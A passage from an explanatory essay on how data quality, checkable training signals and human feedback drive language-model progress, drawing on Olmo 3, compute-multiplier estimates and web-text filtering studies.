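# How data quality, checkable training signals and human feedback drive AI progress

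## Where data, graders and people enter the training of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Developers can improve the model by using more compute (the arithmetic of a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). They can also improve the design of the network and the training procedure, or give the model better material to learn from and better judgements of its output. Providing material and judgements involves tasks as different as choosing which web pages go into the training text, paying a chemist to write out a solution, and running a program to see whether it passes its tests. People once did most of this work, but models and ordinary programs now do a large share of it, and it isn't obvious how much of the rest they could take over.

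Most developers keep their training data private, which makes it hard to see what data, graders and people each contribute. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training, and the institute released the data along with the models. The larger version has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Much stronger models exist, and commercial laboratories presumably do some steps differently, but the sequence of stages is common.

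### From web pages to an assistant

The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots of it, containing 252.6 billion documents. They used a blocklist to exclude spam and adult sites, set limits on length and stray symbols, and filtered out repetitive and non-English documents. These rules removed 84.6% of the documents. Most of the remaining 39 billion or so were duplicates or near-duplicates, and removing those left 9.7 billion.

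A small classifier then scored each remaining page for quality. The team trained it to distinguish examples of good text (collections of explanatory answers and of conversations with chatbots) from a general sample of the web. People therefore defined good text largely by picking those examples, and the classifier applied their definition to billions of pages. Similarly, people chose a set of tests, and a program found the mixture of topics predicted to score best on them. To do this, the team trained many tiny models, 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts test scores from the mixture. The best predicted mixture leaned heavily toward science and software.

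Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses the resulting corpus. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across 5.5 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers and code. Nobody needs to grade the predictions, because the right answer is the token the document's author wrote next.

Next comes a short stage that the team calls midtraining, which uses 100 billion tokens of more concentrated material. Over 57 billion of them come from sources labelled synthetic, which mostly means that a model wrote or rewrote the text. One source started from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and a model produced 100 similar problems for each. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 48.4 before midtraining to 69.7 after the team merged two midtraining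 runs, though it fell somewhat during a later stage for handling long documents. The gain is large for so little text, but it is on the kind of problem that the new text imitates, and MATH is one of the tests in the average.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. It starts with demonstrations, in this case about 2.25 million prompts with worked answers. About 76,000 of the prompts come from a public log of real chatbot conversations. Models wrote most of the answers, chiefly the Chinese reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For one large set of programming prompts, the team generated up to 16 answers to each prompt and kept those that passed tests written by another model, GPT-4.1.

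The next stage uses comparisons, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Human raters usually pick the better answer, and their choices train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. The Olmo 3 team used no raters for the version of the model that reasons at length before answering. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team got one answer from Qwen3 32B and one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B, then labelled the larger model's answer as better, assuming it usually was.

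The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Olmo 3 had about 105,000 such tasks. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a stored one, and for code, a program runs tests. When instructions set precise constraints, such as a length limit, small functions check each one. For open conversation, another model, Qwen3 32B again, gives a score between 0 and 1. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, training can't favor any of them, so when preparing the tasks the team dropped those that its smaller model already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

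The larger model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose with each step. It was 66.2% after demonstrations, 70.7% after comparisons, 72.5% after the first run of reinforcement learning and 78.1% after another three weeks of it.

People contribute throughout Olmo 3's training, though seldom as raters. Annotators worked out which kinds of PDF contain private information, and staff listed websites worth crawling. Subject experts had written the exam questions in one of the reinforcement-learning datasets, and the team tested candidate models with its own informal questions before choosing between them. The human share looks small partly because Olmo 3 relies on QwQ, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 models, whose own training involved human work that can't be counted in an account of Olmo 3.

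### How firmly something outside the model fixes the score

A grounded signal is a training signal determined by something outside the model, such as running code, a known answer or a measured outcome. The table lists signals from most to least grounded.

| Signal | What settles the score | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A program verifies every step of a proof in a formal language | The formal statement may not express the theorem that people had in mind |
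| Unit tests | The code runs, and its outputs match the expected ones or don't | Thin or mistaken tests let bad code through |
| Known final answer | A program compares the answer with a stored one | A lucky guess or a bad argument can end in the right number |
| Expert with a rubric | A specialist's written criteria, applied one at a time | The criteria leave out something that matters |
| Ordinary rater | A person's impression of which answer is better | Fluent mistakes look right to someone who can't check them |
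| Model as judge | Another model's score | The judge may share the blind spots of the model in training |
| The model's own confidence | How probable the model finds its answer, or how often it repeats it | Nothing corrects a mistake that the model makes consistently |

Tests rank only slightly above stored answers in this order. A stored answer to an arithmetic problem is as reliable as any other signal, and tests rank higher mainly because they exercise the whole program, while a final answer shows only the last line of the work. The reliability of tests also depends heavily on who wrote them. For several of Olmo 3's programming datasets, models rewrote the problem and wrote both the solution and the tests. The team then ran the code, kept the examples whose solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and discarded the tests that failed. Running the code is an outside check, but the expected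 outputs came from a model, so if the solution and the tests share an error, it stays in the data and the grader rewards it.

Signals near the top are practical as well as hard to fool. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that setting a hard problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. A grader can therefore be much less capable than the model it grades.

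These signals cover a narrow range of tasks. A proof checker, for example, cannot grade a letter of condolence. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a smaller Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning on precise instructions alone, its instruction-following scores rose but its scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, fell. Mixing in the other tasks, including those scored by the judge model, kept both up. Ettinger and colleagues credit the judge, a grader near the bottom of the table, with keeping the replies well formed. This only partly protected the larger model, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1 during the extra three weeks of training, while its score on one instruction test rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

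### What makes data good

People often confuse two meanings of "data quality". One is whether a document is grammatical, informative and not too repetitive. The other is how useful the data is for the tasks that developers test, whatever the individual pages look like.

In *What is data quality?*, Xie argues that quality should mean usefulness, measured by how well a model scores on the relevant tasks after training on the data, with the model, compute and training procedure held fixed. He uses a thought experiment to argue against scoring documents one by one. If the highest-scoring page on the web had a million copies, selecting the best million documents would return that page a million times. Removing duplicates fixes this case, but the problem is general, because a page's score contains no information about the rest of the corpus.

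He treats quality as a property of the process that generates the data, because any single dataset is partly the result of chance and the right process changes with the budget. Olmo 3 supports the point about budgets. The team needed to draw 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. They got better results by taking several copies of the top 5% by quality score and filling the quota with single copies of other pages than by simply taking the top quarter. They capped repetition at seven copies.

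In Olmo 3's comparison stage, the two meanings of quality led to different judgments of the same answers. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on a set of ten tests, against 70.3 for a 7-billion-parameter development version of Olmo, so its answers should be better when judged individually. Yet when the team trained Olmo further on those answers as demonstrations, all ten scores dropped and the average fell to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the answers were weaker than the demonstrations Olmo had already trained on. When the team instead paired the same answers with poor ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained Olmo to prefer the better of each pair, the average rose to 72.9. The results come from one development model and the explanation is a guess, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that quality is a property of the document itself.

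Defining quality by test scores encourages developers to pick data that resemble the tests. Xie concedes that this is a form of test leakage, but he thinks it matters less than it seems to, because the real test is what users do with the model. He recommends keeping some benchmarks out of the process, and the Olmo team held back four. On the mathematics tests that guided the team's choices, its 32-billion-parameter base model (the model before post-training) scored 61.9, almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 62.0. On the held-back mathematics benchmark, it scored 29.6 to Llama's 40.3. This suggests some tuning to the familiar tests, though I wouldn't conclude much from one benchmark, because Google's Gemma 3 27B shows much the same drop.

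For asking what a corpus is missing, Forethought uses a division that it credits to Herbie Bradley.

- **Quantity** is more of the same, such as more encyclopedia articles, or more programming tasks at the difficulty the developer already has.
- **Quality**, in a narrower sense than Xie's, is data that show the same skills at a higher level: harder tasks, expert solutions, or the old corpus with the worst of it removed.
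- **Coverage** is knowledge and skills that the data don't contain yet. The essay's example is a step-by-step record of someone building a financial model in a spreadsheet, where the earlier data held only finished spreadsheets.

Adding more good text of the usual kind does least to fix gaps in coverage. In one experiment, the Olmo team left mathematics, code and reasoning examples out of midtraining and replaced them with more web text, questions and instructions. The average mathematics score was 27.5, compared with 57.3 for the full mixture, while general question-answering scores barely changed.

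### The compute multiplier

Points on a test are an awkward unit for comparing improvements, because a gain of three points may be trivial at one level and very expensive at another. Researchers often convert the gain into compute instead. Suppose a model needs 10 units of compute to reach some score on the old corpus, and the same model reaches that score on a new corpus with 2 units. The new corpus has a compute multiplier of 5. In general, for a score $s$,

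$$m(s) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(s)}{C_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

where $C$ is the compute that each version needs to reach $s$. A better network design or training procedure gets a multiplier in just the same way, which puts data and design on one scale.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this number the compute efficiency gain. Multiplying it by a developer's actual compute gives "effective compute", the amount the old version would have needed to do as well. Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Better methods and better data both contribute to that fall, so an estimate of it doesn't by itself show how much came from each.

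A multiplier can also change as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's example, the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, over an older design called the LSTM was 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. A small experiment can therefore understate the gain from a change in a large run, or overstate it if the multiplier shrinks with scale.

The multiplier for data also depends on the test. The Olmo team had a model turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and compared two short training runs of equal length, one on web text alone and one with the questions mixed in. Adding the questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 6.1 to 4.5. Taken at face value, these scores imply a multiplier above 1 for general knowledge and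 below 1 for mathematics.

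## The 2019–2025 comparison of better data with better model design

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated software progress by fitting a statistical model to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They conceded that their method could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data. In principle, researchers could separate the two with an experiment that trains old designs on new data and new designs on old data, using the same compute each time, to see which change helps more.

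Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. The latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a sign that the newest corpora could have a larger effect than earlier ones.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one openly published model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe is the network design and training procedure, including the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters after each batch of text) and the learning rate (how large those updates are). The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. The corpora start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, a much larger set of pages selected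 from the whole web using a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

They trained models at five compute budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so at a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. For each recipe and corpus, they tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Every run used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and every model processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

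Loss works for choosing a model size within one corpus, but it can't rank corpora, because some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han therefore scored the finished models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, and plotted score against compute. To get a multiplier from the curves, they took the score that models trained on the older corpus reached at some budget, found the smallest budget at which models trained on the newer corpus reached it, and divided the old budget by the new one. They compared recipes in the same way.

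At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0x and six years of better recipes gave 3.7x. Per year, that is 1.51x for data (1.45x to 1.57x) and 1.24x for recipes (1.19x to 1.29x). Changing both together gave 1.57x a year (1.49x to 1.65x). These ranges cover only one standard deviation either way, so the true value could easily lie outside them. Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty about the recipes to be wider still, because results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and they mainly tuned the learning rate. For OLMo 2, they used the settings its developers had published for small models, an advantage the older recipes didn't have.

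The runs were tiny. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took roughly 100,000 times as much compute.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical and scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they think the Pile would overtake OpenWebText in larger runs. A benchmark of programming or legal questions might well have reversed the order even in runs of this size. The benchmarks used here favour UltraFineWeb, because its classifier is designed to select pages that improve test performance. Some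 of the 12.0x gain is therefore specific to this kind of test. Xie would count that as an improvement in data quality, but a sceptic might not.

### Why 12.0 and 3.7 don't multiply to 44

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. They tested all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and predicted each score by adding a fixed number of points for the recipe and a fixed number for the corpus. These predictions explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% comes from noise and from interactions between recipe and corpus, which can't be separated because each combination has only one training run.

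If the gains were independent in compute as well, their combined multiplier would be about 44x (12.0 × 3.7). But the joint estimate of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x over six years. Multiplying the low ends of the two separate ranges still gives about 26x, which is above the joint range's high end of about 20x. Noise could explain part of the gap, which is a little over two standard deviations if the three errors are unrelated.

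Patel and Han point out that the joint figure isn't the product of the other two, but they don't explain the difference. What follows is an inference. Suppose that every combination's score rises by the same $k$ points whenever compute grows tenfold, and that a better recipe adds $a$ points and a better corpus adds $b$:

$$S = s_0 + k\log_{10} C + a + b$$

The recipe is then equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{a/k}$, the corpus to multiplying it by $10^{b/k}$, and the two together to multiplying it by $10^{(a+b)/k}$, the product of the separate multipliers. This result depends on $k$ being the same for every combination of recipe and corpus. If the new recipe on the new corpus gains more from each tenfold increase in compute, its curve is steeper, so moving down that curve to the old score saves less compute.

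To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up scores, suppose $k$ is 5 points for the old combination and for each single change. A multiplier of 12.0 then corresponds to 5.4 points and a multiplier of 3.7 to 2.8 points, for a total of 8.2. If the combined curve also rises by 5 points per tenfold increase, 8.2 points correspond to a multiplier of about 44. If it rises by 7 points, they correspond to a multiplier of about 15. The score gains add up exactly in both cases, so the 88% can be right even if the multipliers don't multiply.

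If both headline multipliers are measured from the 2019 recipe and corpus, switching to the new recipe after the new corpus adds only about 1.25x. Switching to the new corpus after the new recipe adds about 4x, compared with 12x when only the corpus changes. Averaging over the two orders gives roughly 7x for data and 2.1x for recipes. The ratio between the two multipliers stays the same, but both are smaller than when each change is made alone.

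Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to design and training. They compared a current Transformer with a "retro" one that lacked four improvements made since 2017. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55x, but the measured gain was 1.33x. Against an older LSTM network, the predicted gain was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. They explain the shortfall by arguing that parts suit the system they belong to, just as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Swapping out one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed. Their measurements are somewhat sensitive to method, since the 1.33x gain becomes 2.7x when read off individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

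### How fast software improves overall

A gain of 1.57x a year is well below the usual estimates of software progress. For one such estimate, Ho and colleagues collected published results on two standard text collections, one from Wikipedia and the other the Penn Treebank. They started from a formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, and let the value of each parameter and token grow by a constant percentage every year. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is close to 3x a year. Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of 22,000x, though Ho and colleagues warned that they hadn't directly observed a gain that large in their data.

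In 2026 Anson Ho, the first of those authors, wrote in an Epoch AI newsletter that his best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this figure includes post-training. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, which suggests a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

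These estimates come from models that developers chose to build, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the choice can distort them. Ho's 2024 formula gives every developer in a given year equally good methods. In practice some have better methods than others, and they decide how much data and compute to use partly on that basis. Whitfill's simplified version of the formula, for training data alone, is

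$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

where $L$ is the loss, $D$ the number of training tokens, $Y$ the year, and $B$ and $Y_0$ are constants. The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind that year's trend. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, the yearly improvement relative to the benefit of more data. Ho and colleagues had no measure of $\epsilon$, so their fit omits the last term.

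If developers with better methods use less data because they can win without more, the fit underestimates how much extra data helps. Its estimate of $\beta$ is then too low, and its estimate of progress is too high. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the errors are reversed. Whitfill can't say which is more common. In his simulations, the fit estimated true progress of 45% a year as 93% when method quality and data use had a moderate negative correlation, and as 16.5% when they had an equally strong positive one.

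Whitfill has one hint about the direction: $\beta$ is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04, which would overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. He calls this a first pass, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. The correction applies to the exponential growth rate, so if all of Ho's rate were inflated that much, 3x a year would become about 1.13x. Epoch AI calls the objection potentially devastating but still leans toward several-fold yearly progress, because quite different methods support it.

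Whitfill proposes running experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute and the methods. Patel and Han did that, so his objection doesn't apply to their 1.57x figure, but that figure covers much less than the others.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Web corpora and pretraining recipes, small runs, scored on easy benchmarks | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x (one standard deviation) |
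| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining up to 2023, measured by loss | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, recalculated later with more data) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Design and training methods up to 2023, extrapolated to large runs, measured by loss | 2.1x | none given per year |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | about 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested which inventions produced the 22,000x gain. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network represents word order. Each modern component reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to measure how fast the Transformer's advantage grows with compute.

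In both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute. The exponent is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Solving for the compute at which the two reach equal loss gives

$$m(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

where $C$ is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger, even if nobody invents anything new.

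The other change that helps at scale is a better balance between model size and data. An influential 2020 analysis had led developers to put most new compute into larger models. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, found that training tokens should grow as fast as parameters. Following the older advice becomes less efficient as compute budgets grow.

At 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues credit the move from LSTMs to early Transformers with 352x, the Chinchilla correction with 3.7x and everything else they counted with 2.6x. The total is about 3,360x, and the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. That leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000x. Better data might explain the gap, but so might better tokenizers, many small inventions or error. Error alone would be enough, since their total ranged from 485x to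 35,860x when they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction.

Some readers attributed the unexplained factor (3.18 in the paper's first version) to data. Fogelson, a co-author, replied in an online discussion that the paper doesn't make that claim. He added that the paper explains changes in loss and doesn't address what drove broader improvements in capabilities. All the models in the study were trained on the same corpus, so the experiments couldn't have detected a gain from a better one.

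These results conflict less with Patel and Han's than they seem to, because the two studies measure mostly different changes. Patel and Han's grid starts with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so it excludes the switch from LSTMs. They also chose the best balance of model size and data for every recipe, so even the 2019 recipe includes the Chinchilla correction. Their 3.7x therefore leaves out both of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. It covers only the other refinements since GPT-2, which may have a greater effect in larger runs.

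Canon layers, described in Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2026), are an example of a refinement that small runs miss. They let each token draw directly on the three before it and add little compute. In models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, noise mostly hid their benefit, even though these runs used about 80 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest. With a trillion tokens or more, the benefit appeared in every matched comparison, and at 8 billion parameters the layers cut the training tokens needed for the same MMLU score by about 30%. That is a multiplier of about 1.4 from a single change, which Patel and Han's grid would probably have shown to have no benefit.

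Data still mattered at that size. Allen-Zhu cites tests by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, differed only in their corpus. The model trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, which combines filtering with text that a model has rewritten, scored 3 points higher than one trained on a widely used filtered corpus and 7 higher than one trained on another. Canon layers added 0.8 points at that size, on a somewhat different set of tests. This compares one design change with the whole difference between corpora, so it can't show how much data and design each contributed overall. Careful tuning also helped a lot. Allen-Zhu's ordinary Transformer beat Nvidia's by 2.5 points on the same data and budget, almost as much as the smaller gap between corpora. An experiment that tunes little more than the learning rate could easily misjudge a recipe by that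 much.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into the memory of thousands of chips. A multiplier measured at $10^{19}$ FLOP captures almost none of this benefit, because small runs seldom break down.

### Millidge's argument that most progress is data progress

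Before the experiment, Beren Millidge had argued from his experience in the field that forecasters are wrong to call software progress algorithmic. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, he compares Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He considers their design and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data, because Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of model-written mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-made training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers.

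Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both old and new data with fixed compute, and said he would bet on the data making the bigger difference. Patel and Han ran something close to that test, and the data did make the bigger difference. Their result supports his view only in part, because their corpora aren't the kind of data he had in mind. Most are different selections from the same Common Crawl archive. The grid has no new material from experts, no test of adding model-written text to a corpus and no post-training, so it can't show how much those contributed to Qwen3 or any other recent model.

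Epoch AI regards Millidge's case as the best one for data, and finds better data a more plausible explanation than a long series of inventions. If progress ran at 10x a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a roughly millionfold gain, and the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. Ho's newsletter also points to a year in which capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than changes that need scale do. Ho isn't sure better data is enough to explain the pace, though, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress.

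Counting such gains as data improvements also leaves out some of the compute behind them. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the older BERT, kept 97% of its performance with 3% of the training compute. The apparent multiplier of more than 30 excludes the compute used to train BERT. The same problem arises when a strong model writes the training corpus. Part of the apparent gain from better data comes from compute that someone else used to train the stronger model, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to use.

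## Filtering web text, from DataComp-LM to training without a filter

Most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared differ mainly in which Common Crawl pages their makers kept. Early corpora used hand-written rules. C4, for example, dropped lines that didn't end in punctuation. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers moved from such rules to learned filters. Now a large language model often rates a sample of pages, and a cheaper method extends its ratings to billions more that would be too expensive to rate with the large model.

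Researchers have long disagreed about how strict a filter should be. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) found that aggressive filtering could make a model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that a quality score only approximates what developers want, and that selecting too hard for a high score works against the real goal. Comparisons between corpora couldn't settle the disagreement because the models trained on them usually also differed in design and compute.

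### A controlled test of each step

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares training datasets by keeping the rest of the setup fixed. Participants select text from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens, train models with the same recipe and evaluate them on the same 53 tests. The models range from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest runs use about 600 times the compute of the smallest. The team ran 416 experiments of its own to see which steps of a filtering pipeline matter. The main measure, CORE, averages 22 of the tests on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

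The first step is to extract the text from a page's code, leaving out menus and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version of each page, which many earlier corpora used. Models trained on that version scored 20.7 on CORE, while models trained on text from two stricter extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5. DataComp-LM chose the program with the slightly lower score because it ran eight times faster.

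The team next applied rules from an earlier corpus called RefinedWeb. One rule discards a page unless it contains at least two common English words such as "the" or "with", and another discards pages that repeat too many of their own lines or phrases. A small language classifier removes pages that aren't in English.

The third step removes duplicates, which make a model more likely to memorise passages. Two methods of finding them gave results within 0.2 points of each other, so the team chose the one that could handle more text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 344 million parameters, repeated passages can waste considerable compute when they make up a tenth of the training tokens. Yet a page that many sites have copied is often a good one. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that sampling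 from Li's corpus with its remaining duplicates gave much better results than removing every duplicate first. They suggest setting the number of copies of each page according to its quality, much as the Olmo 3 team did with its best pages.

A classifier then scores the remaining pages. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary RefinedWeb pages and half examples of good text. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with mostly model-written answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier uses only a page's words and pairs of neighbouring words, and in effect gives high scores to pages that read like a clear answer to a question.

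The choice of examples made a large difference. Models with 6.9 billion parameters had a CORE score of 41.0 with the question-and-answer examples and 35.7 with Wikipedia articles. This simple classifier also beat more elaborate methods. In smaller runs, it scored 30.2, compared with 27.5 for using no classifier at all. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful scored 28.6, and ranking pages by how many others link to them scored only 26.1. People's direct ratings of page quality were a poor guide to which pages would help a model, but their posts and votes on the forum helped indirectly.

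The last decision is how many pages to keep. The team trained otherwise identical models on the top 10%, 15% and 20% of pages by score, and the models got CORE scores of 41.0, 39.8 and 38.7. The team chose 10%. Developers usually make such choices with runs much smaller than the final one, so it matters whether small runs predict large ones. Across ten ways of building a corpus, the scores of models with 412 million parameters correlated at 0.885 with those of models with 6.9 billion. This is good evidence that a better method stays better over that range, but it doesn't show that the same cut-off stays best in a much larger run.

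The finished corpus contained 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. The team added code and mathematics to it and trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 64% on MMLU and averaged 45.4 across all 53 tests. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66% on MMLU and averaged 46.3.

That ratio probably overstates how much better the data was. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each parameter, while Li's model had about 370. Each additional token helps less in such long training runs, so part of the saving may come from stopping earlier. A fairer comparison is between two models of the same size and design, each trained on 280 billion tokens of filtered web text. The one trained on Li's corpus scored 50.8% on MMLU, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, scored 37.3%.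 Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the higher score, because removing passages that overlapped with MMLU didn't lower it.

Li's corpus also gave better results alone than with a third of it replaced by Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources, although the same replacement had improved three less strictly filtered corpora. If selected web pages can give better results than carefully edited sources, the classifier must be doing something other than finding text that resembles those sources.

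### What the classifier selects

Developers often assume that a classifier finds web pages resembling the good examples, and that they would train on the examples directly if they had enough of them. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025 under another title) tested this assumption by training 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from a 32-trillion-token web corpus, always keeping enough text to avoid repeating any.

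With most sets of good examples, scores on a test of easy science questions kept rising as the selection became stricter. But for most sets, the models' loss when predicting the good examples themselves fell at first and then rose. For two sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

The explanation lies in what such a classifier computes. If it separates the two groups as well as possible, it ranks a page $x$ by

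$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is the probability of finding such a page among the good examples and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ the probability of finding it in the web corpus. A page can therefore get a high score because it is unlike most of the web, even if it isn't especially typical of the good examples. To check this, Nait Saada and colleagues split one set of good examples into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, the models improved on the top tenth and became much worse on the bottom tenth, which looked more like ordinary web text. The classifier was in effect filtering the good examples too.

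They also tested whether filtered text could beat the text used as the example of quality. They selected the top 20% of the web corpus as "good" text, which was enough to train on without repetition. They then trained a second classifier on that set and used it to select a top 1%. The model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the larger set. Because the larger set was itself loosely filtered web text, the experiment doesn't show that web pages would beat an equally large collection of carefully edited writing.

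Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters are valuable mainly for removing bad text, and advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. Their results fit that advice imperfectly, since models' scores often kept rising as filtering continued well past the point where the obvious junk would be gone. Another of their tests suggests why. They reasoned that if one dataset is cleaner than another, training on it should sometimes make a model better even at predicting the dirtier one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held for corpora with fewer scrambled documents, but not for the classifier's selections. The classifier's ratings seem to track style and subject more than cleanliness. That still counts as quality in Xie's sense, but it leaves open whether models could learn anything from the rejected pages.

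### Training with no filter

All the experiments above had plenty of text for the length of the training run. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied what happens when text is scarce but compute is plentiful. They took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from unfiltered Common Crawl and made filtered versions of them. They then trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters repeatedly on the same text and compared the best result from each version.

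They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of model-written textbooks and articles. All three are much cleaner than raw web text, so a model trained on the unfiltered corpus couldn't achieve a lower loss just by learning to predict junk.

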